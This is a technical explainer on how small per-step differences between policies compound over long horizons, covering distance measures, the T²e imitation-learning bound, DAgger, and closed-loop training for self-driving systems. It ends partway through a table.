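# How small per-step differences between policies lead to distant outcomes over long horizons

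## What it means for two policies to be close, and how differences add up over steps

Over many steps, an agent can choose almost the same action as a trusted reference each time and still end up in situations that the reference would almost never reach. This problem occurs in cars that learn to steer from human drivers, in automatic insulin dosing, and in language models that write long texts or work unattended for days. Roboticists call one form of it compounding error. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) describes how a learner's small errors accumulate and carry it off course, until the gap between its runs and the expert's is far larger than the errors it made on the expert's own data. How much larger depends on what counts as a small difference, whether the environment damps or amplifies it, and whether the differences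 are random or all serve one goal.

### Policies, trajectories and occupancy

A trainee bicycle courier learns a delivery round by following an experienced colleague. At each junction the rider faces a *state*, which includes the location, the lights, the traffic and the parcels left in the bag. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. At the old bridge, for example, the colleague's policy might be to ride straight on 98% of the time and turn left along the canal 2% of the time. The trainee should ride like the colleague, so the colleague's policy is the *reference policy*, from which we measure the trainee's deviation. In other settings, the reference may be a human driver or a language model before further training. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one ride, and the *horizon*, usually written T or H, is the number of steps in it.

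A policy's *occupancy measure* is the share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action. For a rider crossing a town, it could be the share of time spent at each junction. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend comparing policies by occupancy and not only by their action choices, because occupancy also covers the states that an agent reaches. This matters when the measure of success is imperfect. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a fair stand-in for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. But such a stand-in can be wrong by any amount in states that the reference policy, here human driving, seldom or never visits, so there is no reason to trust it once an agent drifts into those states.

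The *per-step deviation* is the distance between two policies' action choices in a single state. The *total deviation* is the distance between their distributions over whole trajectories. A small per-step deviation does not determine the total deviation, partly because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. A trainee who has strayed onto the canal path meets junctions where the colleague never gave a demonstration. Researchers call this change in the situations a learner meets, once its own actions rather than the expert's determine them, *covariate shift*.

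### Two meanings of a small change in action

"Almost the same action" can mean a small difference in the size of an action, as when the trainee turns the handlebars one degree further than the colleague does. It can also mean a small difference in the probability of each action, as when the trainee turns left at the bridge 3% of the time and the colleague does so 2% of the time.

The usual measure of how far apart two probability distributions are is *total variation distance*, the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. It runs from 0 to 1. For a finite list of actions, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is 0.01 at the bridge. Suppose an observer knows both policies, sees what one rider did, and must guess which of two equally likely riders it was. The best possible chance of guessing right is one half plus half the total variation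 distance. For one passage over the bridge, that is 50.5%, compared with 50% for a random guess. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) uses this classical result to work out how many samples such an observer needs.

Measuring the size of the difference between actions requires another distance. A common one is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Two policies can be very close in Wasserstein distance and as far apart as possible in total variation. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (Maran, Metelli and Restelli, 2022) gives a simple example. Suppose an expert takes one definite action in each state, and an imitator takes that action plus a tiny fixed push. The Wasserstein distance equals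 the size of the push, so it can be as small as one likes. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because the imitator never takes exactly the expert's action, and a precise enough measurement of a single action would tell the two policies apart.

Some randomness in the actions reduces this contrast but doesn't remove it. In a plot by Maran and colleagues, two wide bell curves 1 unit apart have a total variation distance of about 0.38, while two narrow ones only 0.4 apart have a distance of about 1. Total variation distance can also be small when the actions occasionally differ by a lot. A courier who copies the colleague perfectly, except for turning the handlebars sharply at one junction in a thousand, has a per-step total variation distance of 0.001.

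All this has consequences for what a learner can promise. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that earlier guarantees for imitation assume a learner able to match the expert in total variation or a similar measure, which is not feasible for deterministic policies with continuous actions. For steering angles and motor torques one has to follow the size of the difference through the dynamics instead. Suppose, as a toy model, that the surroundings multiply the existing gap between two riders' paths by a factor $a$ at each step, and that the trainee adds a fresh push $h$. After T steps the gap is

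$$h\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{T-1}).$$

With $a = 0.9$, the gap never exceeds 10 pushes, no matter how many steps there are. With $a = 1$, it is $T$ pushes after $T$ steps, and with $a = 1.1$, it is about 138,000 pushes after only 100 steps. The direction of the pushes also matters. When $a = 1$, ten thousand pushes of random sign mostly cancel and leave a typical gap of about 100 pushes, compared with 10,000 if they all point the same way. Small departures that all serve one end are called a *directed deviation*, as opposed to random errors.

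Maran and colleagues prove a limit on lost reward in terms of Wasserstein distance. Their proof requires the value of an action to change smoothly with the action and the state. The standard way to ensure this is to require that the environment and the policy both be fairly insensitive to small changes, a condition they call "very demanding and often unrealistic".

### Counting up to the first disagreement

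Differences in probability can be added up over steps in general, without knowing the dynamics. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine et al., 2015) uses this sum to justify training a policy through a series of limited changes. The sum is derived using a technique called *coupling*. If two policies have total variation distance $e$ in some state, bar charts of their action probabilities, laid one over the other, overlap in an area of $1-e$. A single random draw can therefore choose an action for each policy so that the two actions match with probability $1-e$, while each action still follows its own policy's distribution exactly. The paper compares this to sampling from both policies with the same random seed, where the results agree for at least a fraction $1-e$ of seeds.

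Now start both riders in the same state, and let the lights and the traffic fall alike for both. As long as the riders have agreed so far, they are still in the same state, and they agree again with probability at least $1-e$. They agree at all T steps with probability at least $(1-e)^T$, and so

$$P(\text{trajectories differ}) \le 1-(1-e)^T.$$

The same quantity, $1-(1-e)^T$, is also an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two distributions over trajectories, because an event can be more likely for one rider than for the other only through rides on which they split. For $e = 0.001$, the bound is 9.5% at 100 steps, 63% at 1,000 and 99.995% at 10,000. It is close to $eT$ in short runs and of little use well beyond $1/e$ steps, where it is close to 100%, the largest value the distance can take.

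The argument covers the ride only up to the first disagreement. Until then, both riders are in states that the colleague could also have reached, so $e$ has to hold only in those states. After that, we assume nothing and count the rest of the ride as lost, although a real trainee may turn round at the next corner. *Recoverability* means how little harm one wrong action does if the expert takes over afterwards. When recovery is easy, the limit greatly overstates the harm, but when it is hard, the total harm from small errors can grow with the square of the horizon.

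Requiring a deviation of at most 0.001 in every such state is also demanding. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) uses only the average over the states that the expert visits. It covers runs with no fixed end and discounts the future, so each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before and the effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. A disagreement in one state may lead to a different next state, and the gap accumulates as this repeats. The paper's upper bound on the total variation distance between the two policies' state occupancy measures is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average per-step distance. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an effective horizon of 100 steps, an average of 0.001 gives a bound of 9.9%, very near the coupling figure for 100 steps. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the bound is 99.9%, which is barely a restriction because the distance can never exceed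 100%.

### Adding up KL divergence

The other common yardstick for probabilities is the *KL divergence*, the average log-ratio of the probabilities that two distributions give:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms, KL divergence is measured in nats. It averages over actions drawn from P, so swapping P and Q generally changes its value. If P ever takes an action that Q gives zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

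Its great convenience over long runs is the chain rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write out the proof for language models, where a step is one token (a word or a piece of one) and the state is the text so far. The same proof works for the couriers. The probability of a trajectory is a long product, with one factor for each choice by the policy and one for each response of the surroundings. Divide one policy's product by the other's and the surroundings cancel, because they respond to a given action in the same way whoever takes it. The logarithm turns what remains into a sum over steps. Averaging over P's runs then gives

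$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{run}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{KL}\text{ at step }t],$$

with the expectation over the states that P reaches. This is an exact equality, whereas coupling yields only an upper limit.

Pinsker's inequality uses the summed KL to bound the total variation between the two policies' runs, which is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. If the policies differ by 0.001 nats per step, the KL over $T$ steps is $0.001\,T$ and the bound is $\sqrt{T/2000}$. The bound reaches 1 at 2,000 steps, and since total variation never exceeds 1, it gives no information for runs of that length or longer.

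| Steps | Limit if total variation is at most 0.001 a step | Run's KL at 0.001 nats a step | Pinsker's limit on total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 nats | 22% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 nat | 71% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 2 nats | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 nats | 100% |

The two halves of the table do not describe equally close policies. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.001 nats allows a total variation distance of up to 2.2% at a single step. Coupling with 2.2% at every step would give a limit of about 90% at 100 steps, while adding up the KL first and then converting gives 22%. The coupling limit grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the KL limit grows only with the square root of that number. Li and colleagues compare the two limits. For a text of 4,096 tokens with at most 0.0001 nats of divergence at any token, the coupling limit passes 1 after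 about 140 tokens, while the KL limit is still about 0.45 at the last token.

Two policies can still produce some of the same trajectories when an upper bound on their total variation reaches 100%. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality states that total variation is at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $e$ is now the base of natural logarithms. This bound stays below 100% for any finite divergence, and in the same example it is 93% at 2,000 steps.

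Two policies can have a small KL over a whole run and still differ greatly in a rare state. Li and colleagues give an example in which one state occurs with probability $p$, the policies differ there by 1 nat, and they agree everywhere else. The KL over the whole run is then $p$, which can be arbitrarily close to zero while the difference in that state stays at 1 nat.

### When the total comes near its limit

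Both sums are upper limits, and the same per-step distance can lead to very different totals. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, gives two examples of $n$ independent steps, each with a total variation distance of $1/n$. In the first, the reference never takes a certain action, and the other policy takes it with probability $1/n$. The total is more than 63%, because seeing that action even once proves that the run came from the other policy. In the second, both policies toss nearly fair coins, one biased very slightly towards heads and the other towards tails, and the total is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 3% for a thousand steps. At that length, an observer guessing which policy produced a run would be right 82% of the time in the first example and less than 52% of the time in the second.

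Avital and colleagues give a formula that accounts for the gap. They score each observed action by dividing the difference between its probabilities under the two policies by their sum. For independent steps, the total variation distance is, up to a constant factor, the expected square root of the sum of the squared scores, capped at 1. A single action that only one policy ever takes scores plus or minus 1. The nearly fair coins score $1/n$ per toss, a bias so small that it takes many tosses to distinguish from chance. If one courier turns left at 50.1% of junctions and another at 50%, their expected numbers of left turns differ by one standard deviation only after about 250,000 junctions.

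Independent steps are a special case, though, in which early actions don't affect what comes later. In driving, medical treatment and text generation, early actions shape later states, so we have to measure how close a particular system comes to its limit.

### Different, improbable and impossible

People who say that a long run "ended up somewhere else" may mean that its trajectory differs from the reference's, that it reached a state that is very improbable under the reference, or that it reached one that is impossible under the reference. These three claims require different evidence.

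A different trajectory is the weakest kind of difference in outcome. Two rides can diverge at one side street and still finish at the same depot, so a 63% chance that they differ somewhere is compatible with no difference in where they end. The total variation distance between the distributions of final states, or of any other summary of a run, is never larger than the distance between the distributions of whole trajectories, and it may be much smaller. The information theory notes on MIT OpenCourseWare contain the matching rule for KL divergence, the data-processing inequality.

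Reaching an improbable state is harder, but small per-step deviations can be enough. Suppose the colleague strays onto the motorway at one junction in a billion, and the trainee at one in a thousand. The total variation distance at each junction is still only about 0.001. Over a thousand junctions, the trainee gets onto the motorway with probability 63%, and the colleague with probability one in a million. Limiting total variation distance gives only coarse protection against such differences, since a total of 0.1 still allows an outcome to have probability 10% under one policy and almost zero under the other.

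KL divergence is more sensitive than total variation to how rarely the colleague makes the turn, provided it is averaged over the trainee's rides. That average is 0.0128 nats per junction, or nearly 13 nats over the thousand junctions. Averaged over the colleague's rides, the divergence is 0.001 nats per junction, or 1 nat in all, because the colleague almost never makes the turn. A cap on KL divergence averaged over the agent's own runs therefore restricts rare events more tightly than a cap on total variation does.

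If the colleague steers deterministically, a trainee who turns the handlebars one degree further immediately reaches a position that is impossible under the reference policy, meaning it has probability zero, even though it is only a few centimetres from a familiar one. Reaching an impossible state is therefore not a cause for alarm on its own.

If the agent takes only actions to which the reference gives positive probability, it can never reach a state that is impossible under the reference. Any trajectory the agent can produce is a finite sequence of actions and responses from the environment. Each action has positive probability under the reference, and each response has the same positive probability under both policies, so their product, the probability of the trajectory under the reference, is also positive. The outcome of such a run can therefore be unprecedented only in the sense that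 the reference almost never reaches it. For example, if the only route to a state requires a hundred successive choices that the reference makes one time in a hundred each, the reference reaches that state with probability at most $10^{-200}$, so nobody will ever observe it doing so, even though it is possible.

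## Imitating a driver: from small steering errors to falling off the track

By the late 1980s, covariate shift was a practical problem for anyone training a car to steer by imitating a human driver. Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University was then building ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that used camera images to steer a converted Chevrolet van. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) calls this the seminal work in imitation learning. Pomerleau recognised the problem from the start and found a partial remedy.

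### ALVINN and the missing examples

ALVINN was a network that turned a 30-by-32-pixel camera image into a steering direction. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained the first version on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres further on. The images included views from off centre as well as from the middle of the road. On new artificial images, the network came within two notches of the correct turn, on a scale of 45, about 90% of the time. Despite its errors, it steered the real van along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second. A poor choice at one image probably did little harm because the next image showed the van slightly off centre, and the network had been trained on such positions.

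Artificial images took hours to generate, and a network trained on gentle curves did badly on a sharp real one, so Pomerleau switched to training the network on real images while a person drove the van. *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991) describes the difficulty this created. A good driver keeps to the middle of the road, so every training image shows the road from there, paired with the steering that suits that position. No image shows the road from a metre too far left, paired with a turn to the right. The better the person drives, the fewer examples of recovery the network gets. When the network drives, it sometimes strays, and the camera image is then unlike any in the training data.

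Pomerleau's remedy was to use software to create examples of the van out of place. The software shifted each image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and moved nearby parts of the scene more than distant ones to keep the perspective right. It also corrected the driver's steering direction for each shifted view, to allow for the extra distance from the centre. Each moment of driving thus yielded 15 examples, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.75 metres out of place. After about five minutes of training on a person's driving at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive by itself for up to half a mile at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. *Knowledge-based Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Robot Driving* (Pomerleau, 1993) describes a later version that reached 55 miles per hour.

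Shifting images works for sideways errors because simple geometry gives the correct steering for a position the driver never took. It doesn't help when a car has braked too late behind a lorry. In that case, somebody has to show what a good driver would do next.

### How an error rate e can cost T²e

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how much worse than the expert a learner can do if it trains only on the states the expert visits. Suppose the learner chooses a different action from the expert a fraction $e$ of the time in those states. A run has $T$ steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, where 1 might stand for a step spent off the road. The learner's extra penalty over the whole run can be as high as $T^2e$. It would be only about $Te$ if the learner made about $Te$ mistakes and each affected only the step where it happened.

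The derivation starts from the first disagreement, as the coupling argument did, and then counts the remaining steps, all of which could be lost. Let $e_t$ be the learner's error rate in the states that the expert occupies at step $t$. These rates average $e$ over the run, so they add up to $Te$.

1. Until its first mistake, the learner is in a state that the expert could also have reached by the same actions. The probability that the first mistake happens at step $t$ is therefore at most $e_t$.
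2. From step $t$ to the end, $T-t+1$ steps remain. Each costs at most 1 more than it would have cost the expert, so a first mistake at step $t$ adds at most $T-t+1$.
3. Multiplying each probability by its cost and adding up gives an expected extra cost of at most $\sum_t e_t\,(T-t+1)$.
4. No step has more than $T$ steps remaining, so the sum is at most $T\sum_t e_t = T \times Te = T^2e$.

If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum in line 3 is $eT(T+1)/2$, about half of $T^2e$. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025), lecture notes from a course that Bagnell taught, gives almost the same figure, $eT(T-1)/2$, because it doesn't count the step where the mistake happens.

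The limit is so high because $e$ measures errors only in states the expert visits. Once the learner has left those states, it may choose wrongly every time without raising $e$.

For an example in which one mistake cannot be undone, take a road along a cliff. At each step on the road, the learner steers over the edge with probability $e$. From then on every step costs 1, including the step of the mistake. The expert never goes over and pays nothing. The learner is over the edge by step $t$ with probability $1-(1-e)^t$, so its expected cost is

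$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right].$$

With an error probability of $e = 0.001$ per step and a run of $T = 100$ steps, the learner loses about 4.9 steps per run on average. It falls off the track in 9.5% of runs and loses about 51 steps on average when it does. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the same error rate would lead to an average loss of 0.1 steps, about a fiftieth as much.

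| Steps | Cost if each mistake costs one step | Cost if a mistake cannot be undone | Limit $T^2e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The limit reaches the highest cost possible at $1/e$ steps, here 1,000, and like the coupling limit it is of little use beyond that.

A learner can reach the full $T^2e$ if it makes all its mistakes at the start. Suppose it has a 10% chance of error at the first of 100 steps and none afterwards. Its average error rate is only 0.001 per step, but a mistake at the first step loses all 100 steps, so the expected loss is 10 steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item of a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to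 work from its own previous prediction, so a wrong item spoils the ones after it. The formula for that example gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps at $e = 0.001$.

$T^2e$ is a worst case for one way of measuring error. Later work found that the growth with horizon disappears under some conditions and becomes exponential under others that involve continuous actions.

### Recoverability

On most roads, a driver who drifts half a metre to the left can steer back. Ross and colleagues bring this into the calculation with a number $u$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then letting the expert do everything else until the end of the run. The number $u$ is an upper limit on what one wrong action can add:

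$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,\text{expert's action}) \le u.$$

Duisterhof and colleagues compare a walker on a wide, flat field with one on a narrow mountain ridge, who may misstep just as often. A misstep on the field does almost no harm, so $u$ is small, but one on the ridge may end the walk, so $u$ can be as large as $T$.

A small $u$ means that the *expert* recovers well, so the learner benefits from it only if it also chooses well in the states it reaches itself. A learner that has seen only the middle of the road may keep drifting from a position that any human driver would correct without thinking.

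Suppose it does, and let $e$ now stand for its error rate in its own states. The proof imagines a relay in which the learner drives the first $k$ steps and the expert drives the rest. With $k=0$ the expert drives the whole way, and with $k=T$ the learner does. Now compare the relay in which the learner hands over after $k$ steps with the one in which it hands over after $k-1$. Both arrive at step $k$ in the same distribution of states, since the learner has driven up to that point in both, and the expert takes over after step $k$ in both. They differ only in who chooses the action at step $k$. If the learner makes the expert's choice, nothing changes, and if it doesn't, the cost rises by at most $u$. Handing one more step to the learner therefore adds at most $u$ times its error rate at that step. Adding this up over all $T$ handovers gives

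$$\text{learner's cost} \le \text{expert's cost} + uTe.$$

For 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.1 if $u = 1$ and at most 0.5 if $u = 5$. If $u = 100$, it is at most 10, which is $T^2e$ again. So training in the learner's own states doesn't improve the guarantee on the cliff road, where only a lower error rate would reduce the bound.

### SMILe and DAgger

The states the learner visits depend on its policy, and its policy depends on the states it trained on. One way to break this circle is to train a separate policy for each time step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies lead to. But a drive of $T$ steps then needs $T$ policies, which is impractical when the drive is long.

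SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), from the 2010 paper, instead starts with the expert in full control and gradually moves control to the learner. In each round, it trains a new policy to imitate the expert in the states that the current mixture of expert and learned policies reaches, then gives the new policy a small part of the expert's share of the decisions. At every step, SMILe randomly picks which member of the mixture acts, according to their shares. With the setting that Ross and colleagues used, the expert's share shrinks by a tenth per round and is about 12% after 20 rounds, when SMILe removes the expert and scales up the other shares. Its weakness is that early policies stay in the mixture. By the formula for the shares, the first policy, which trained only on the expert's own driving, still makes about 11% of the decisions at the end.

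DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, keeps the examples from every round but keeps only one policy.

1. *Start with an empty dataset.*
2. *Choose any initial policy.* In practice this choice doesn't matter, because the expert usually drives the whole first round.
3. *Repeat the next five lines for N rounds.*
4. *Set who drives.* At each step of round $i$ the expert acts with probability $\beta_i$ and the current policy acts otherwise. The simplest version sets $\beta_1 = 1$ and every later $\beta_i$ to 0, so the expert drives the first round and the learner all the others.
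5. *Drive, and record the states along the way.* From the second round on, these include the states to which the learner's own mistakes lead.
6. *Label every state with the expert's action.* While the learner drives, a human expert holds a joystick and steers as if in control. The program records the joystick but doesn't obey it, so the car carries on into whatever trouble it was heading for, and each new state gets a label too.
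7. *Add the new examples to all the earlier ones.* This prevents the next policy from losing what earlier rounds taught.
8. *Train a new policy on the whole dataset,* by ordinary supervised learning.
9. *After the last round, return the policy that performs best on validation data.*

Each round adds a smaller fraction of the total data than the one before, so successive policies change less and less, and the states a policy trained on become nearly the same as the states it reaches. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$, at least one of the policies has a total cost no higher than the expert's plus $uTe$ plus a constant, where $e$ is the error rate of the best single policy over all the states collected. The theorem doesn't guarantee that $e$ is small. The dataset now contains awkward positions near the edge of the road as well as ordinary driving,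 and a simple policy may not be able to fit both. As Bagnell puts it, either the supervised learning problem becomes too hard, or one of the policies does well over the full run. The proof also requires a strongly convex training loss, which deep neural networks don't have, although Bagnell reports that the method works remarkably well without it.

### Falling off Star Track

Ross and colleagues tested these methods on Super Tux Kart, a racing game similar to Mario Kart. Their course, Star Track, floats in space, so the kart can fall off, and the game puts it back in the centre of the track when it does. The kart drove at a fixed speed. Five times a second, a linear controller set the steering to a weighted sum of the colour values in a screen image of 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert supplied the correct joystick positions. One lap gave about 1,000 examples, and SMILe and DAgger each ran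 for 20 one-lap rounds.

| Method | Falls per lap |
|---|---|
| Plain supervised learning | about 3 to 4, however much data it has |
| SMILe, after 20 rounds | about 2 |
| DAgger, after 5 rounds | almost none |
| DAgger, after 15 rounds | none |

The figure for plain supervised learning comes from Bagnell's later account of the experiment. At about 1,000 decisions per lap, it amounts to one fall every 250 to 330 decisions. Training on more of the expert's laps made no difference, because the laps were all very similar and contained almost no recoveries.

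Neither overfitting nor the simplicity of a linear controller explains the falls. Bagnell reports that the first controller's errors on held-out examples of the expert's driving were close to its errors on the training examples, and DAgger produced a linear controller that stayed on the track. The first controller fell off several times a lap even though it was a success by the usual standards of supervised learning.

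The experiment supports the mechanism behind the $T^2e$ limit more than the formula. Joystick positions are continuous, so a learner almost never matches the driver's exactly, and counting every mismatch as a mistake would put $e$ near 1. The game also puts the kart back on the track after a fall, which limits how long the effects of a mistake can last. Bagnell suggests reading $T$ as the time over which one mistake can have effects, and on Star Track that is much shorter than a lap.

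In *Super Mario Bros.*, the team's other game, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, and the learner chose which of four buttons to press. The expert always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The plain supervised learner sometimes got too close and then stayed stuck against the obstacle until time ran out, because no example covered that position. The expert could easily have recovered from this mistake, so $u$ was small, but the learner often lost the rest of the stage. DAgger's policies learned to get unstuck and travelled an average of 2,980 units per stage, on stages about 4,250 units long. When the expert also made half of the decisions in the second round, and half as many in each round after that, the average was 3,030. Ross and colleagues suspect that the simpler version collected too many examples of Mario stuck in the same place.

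The same paper includes a task in which actions hardly affect later inputs. A program reads handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. DAgger improved accuracy modestly, from 83.6% of letters with plain supervised training to 85.5%. The program's guesses don't change the images of later letters, so mistakes have little chance to compound.

### Closed-loop training in 2025 and 2026

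On public roads, letting the learned policy drive (line 5 of DAgger) is dangerous, and having an expert label the states it visits (line 6) is expensive. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026), a paper on predicting vehicle paths, notes that manual labelling limits how far the method can scale. Recent driving systems therefore let the policy make its mistakes in simulators built from recorded drives, and use software to generate the corrections. This is called *closed-loop* training, because the policy's actions determine its next inputs. Training on a fixed recording is called *open-loop*.

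Later systems extended ALVINN's use of shifted images. NVIDIA's steering network PilotNet trained on shifted and rotated views, as *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) recounts. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance software, estimated the distance to every point in a recorded image and redrew the scene from wherever the policy had steered the car. This works within about 4 metres of the recorded position, beyond which the redrawn images become visibly faulty. The faults also depend on how far the car is out of place, and the policy learned to use them as a clue to the right action, even though a real camera would not produce them.

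Their alternative is a *world model*, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's position. A companion model produces the corrections. It also receives images and positions from a few seconds later in the recorded drive, and plans a path that rejoins the human's route. In 1,500 test runs, Goff and colleagues pushed the simulated car half a metre off its line over 25 frames. The generated video showed the shift but understated its size. The company has used policies trained this way in its product on real roads.

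*OPTED* (Da Col, Igl and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the original DAgger. Its teacher is a driving policy that learned by trial and error in a fast simulator, which provides maps and the positions of other vehicles but no camera images. The camera-based student drives through reconstructions of real scenes, and at each state it reaches, the teacher takes over in the fast simulator to show what should happen next. The paper compares this method with other kinds of further training for TransFuser, an existing driving model, in 441 scenes kept out of training. One alternative, RoaD, trains the model on its own drives but guides them back towards the human's recorded path.

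| Further training | Score in closed-loop driving | Average distance from the human's path over 3 seconds, open-loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 4.34 m |
| Plain imitation of recorded drives | 12.8% | 0.60 m |
| RoaD | 32.9% | 0.75 m |
| OPTED | 41.8% | 1.67 m |

Plain imitation brought the model closest to the human's path but made it the worst driver of the four. But it improved a second model, VaVAM, raising its score from 3.9% to 25.2%, while OPTED raised it to 37.1%. A model can also score higher and still cause more collisions. TransFuser caused a collision in 10.2% of scenes before any further training and in 23.4% after OPTED.

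In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each ingredient contributes. They adapted openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driving model, and tested it in 433 reconstructed scenes. A run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route corridor. Otherwise it scores up to 1, depending on progress. During closed-loop training, the policy drove through other scenes. For most of the states it reached, a program with access to the map computed a path that would return the car to the route within 2 to 3 seconds. The program gave no such path if the car was more than 5 metres or 60 degrees off.

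The original model could not follow a route through junctions. It scored 0.377 and failed by leaving the road or the route in 132 scenes. Much of the improvement came before any closed-loop training, when further training on human recordings, with route information added, raised the score to 0.766 and cut those failures to 56. Five rounds of closed-loop training then raised the score to 0.907 and cut the failures to 16, with most of this gain coming in the first two rounds.

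Leaving out the corrected examples from the policy's own drives lowered the final score by 0.117. The training data also included recorded scenes viewed from up to a metre to the side or a few degrees askew, much as in ALVINN's training. Leaving these out lowered the score by 0.063, even though all the policy's own drives remained in the data. Gao and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that the shifted views helped because they surround every recorded moment, whereas the policy's own drives cover only the mistakes that earlier versions happened to make. In trials on earlier versions of the model, directly imitating the human recordings of the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Once the car is somewhere the human never was, the recordings describe a different position at a different time, so they are a poor guide to correcting the policy's own mistakes.

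These figures come from scenes that the team also used to choose its recipe, so they may overstate its performance, but the system also placed third in a competition with hidden test scenes. A more basic limitation is that the other vehicles in the simulator repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. *RoG-DAgger* (2026), which applies a version of DAgger in the driving simulator CARLA, makes a similar assumption over short periods when it predicts other traffic. When a policy swerves towards a neighbouring car in such a simulation, the result doesn't show how that driver would have reacted. Gao and colleagues restricted their corrections to steering and never gave the policy an example of slowing down. It ran into something ahead in 15 scenes both before and after the closed-loop rounds.

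## Imitating a walker and an Atari player: when error does not grow with task length

*Behaviour cloning*, the usual name for supervised learning from an expert's recorded runs, doesn't have to get worse as tasks get longer, although the $T^2e$ limit suggests that it does. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the share of the reward behaviour cloning loses depends on the number of recorded runs but not on their length. On Star Track, by contrast, more laps of the expert's driving did nothing to reduce the learner's falls.

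### From mistakes per step to runs with a mistake

The $T^2e$ limit assumes a known error rate $e$ and doesn't specify how many demonstrations it takes to reach that rate. By the usual estimate, a learner choosing among $M$ candidate policies reduces $e$ to about $\ln M/n$ with $n$ demonstrations. If a run can earn at most $R$ in total, the loss is then at most about $RT\ln M/n$. With up to 1 point per step, $R$ equals $T$, so the limit again grows with the square of the horizon.

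If the same policy acts at every step, the two worst cases in this argument can't occur together, although each half of the argument is tight separately. Suppose there are 100 demonstrations of 1,000 steps each, and a candidate policy disagrees with the expert at 1% of steps. If its mistakes are spread evenly over all runs, each run has about 10, and we can rule the policy out immediately from the recordings. It can agree with all 100 recordings only if its mistakes are concentrated in a few runs. A policy that is wrong throughout one run in 100 and right in all the others has a 37% chance of matching every recording, but it loses at most 1% of the reward, however long the runs are.

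The proof makes this precise for a deterministic expert, one who always takes the same action in the same state.

1. *Train with log-loss.* The learner picks the policy with the smallest sum of $\ln(1/\text{probability})$ over all the recorded actions.
2. *Read the sum as a score for whole runs.* The surroundings cancel, as in the chain rule for KL divergence, so the learner ends up with the policy that makes the recorded trajectories, taken whole, most probable.
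3. *Limit the distance between trajectories.* The *squared Hellinger distance* is the sum of $(\sqrt{P}-\sqrt{Q})^2$ over all trajectories, where $P$ and $Q$ are their probabilities under the two policies. Standard results on maximum likelihood keep it below $2\ln(M/\delta)/n$, except with probability $\delta$. Here $n$ counts whole runs, and $T$ does not appear.
4. *Turn the distance into a chance of disagreement.* The probability that learner and expert disagree at least once in a run is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance. It is the same whichever of them drives, because a run without disagreement consists of the expert's actions in both cases. The older argument paid a factor of $T$ for moving from the expert's states to the learner's, and this one pays nothing.
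5. *Count the cost.* A run without disagreement loses nothing, and any other run loses at most $R$.

The loss is therefore at most $8R\ln(2M/\delta)/n$. For a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, that is $140R/n$, so 14,000 demonstrations limit the loss to about 1% of $R$, whether a run has 50 steps or 50,000. Training does not use the reward, and the guarantee rests on the closeness of whole trajectories, so it holds for every way of scoring a run from 0 to $R$.

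The rates depend on how reward grows with the length of the run and on whether the same policy is used at every step. The table below gives the rates without constant factors. In the last column, $M$ is the number of candidate policies for a single step.

| Reward | One policy shared by all steps | A separate policy for each step |
|---|---|---|
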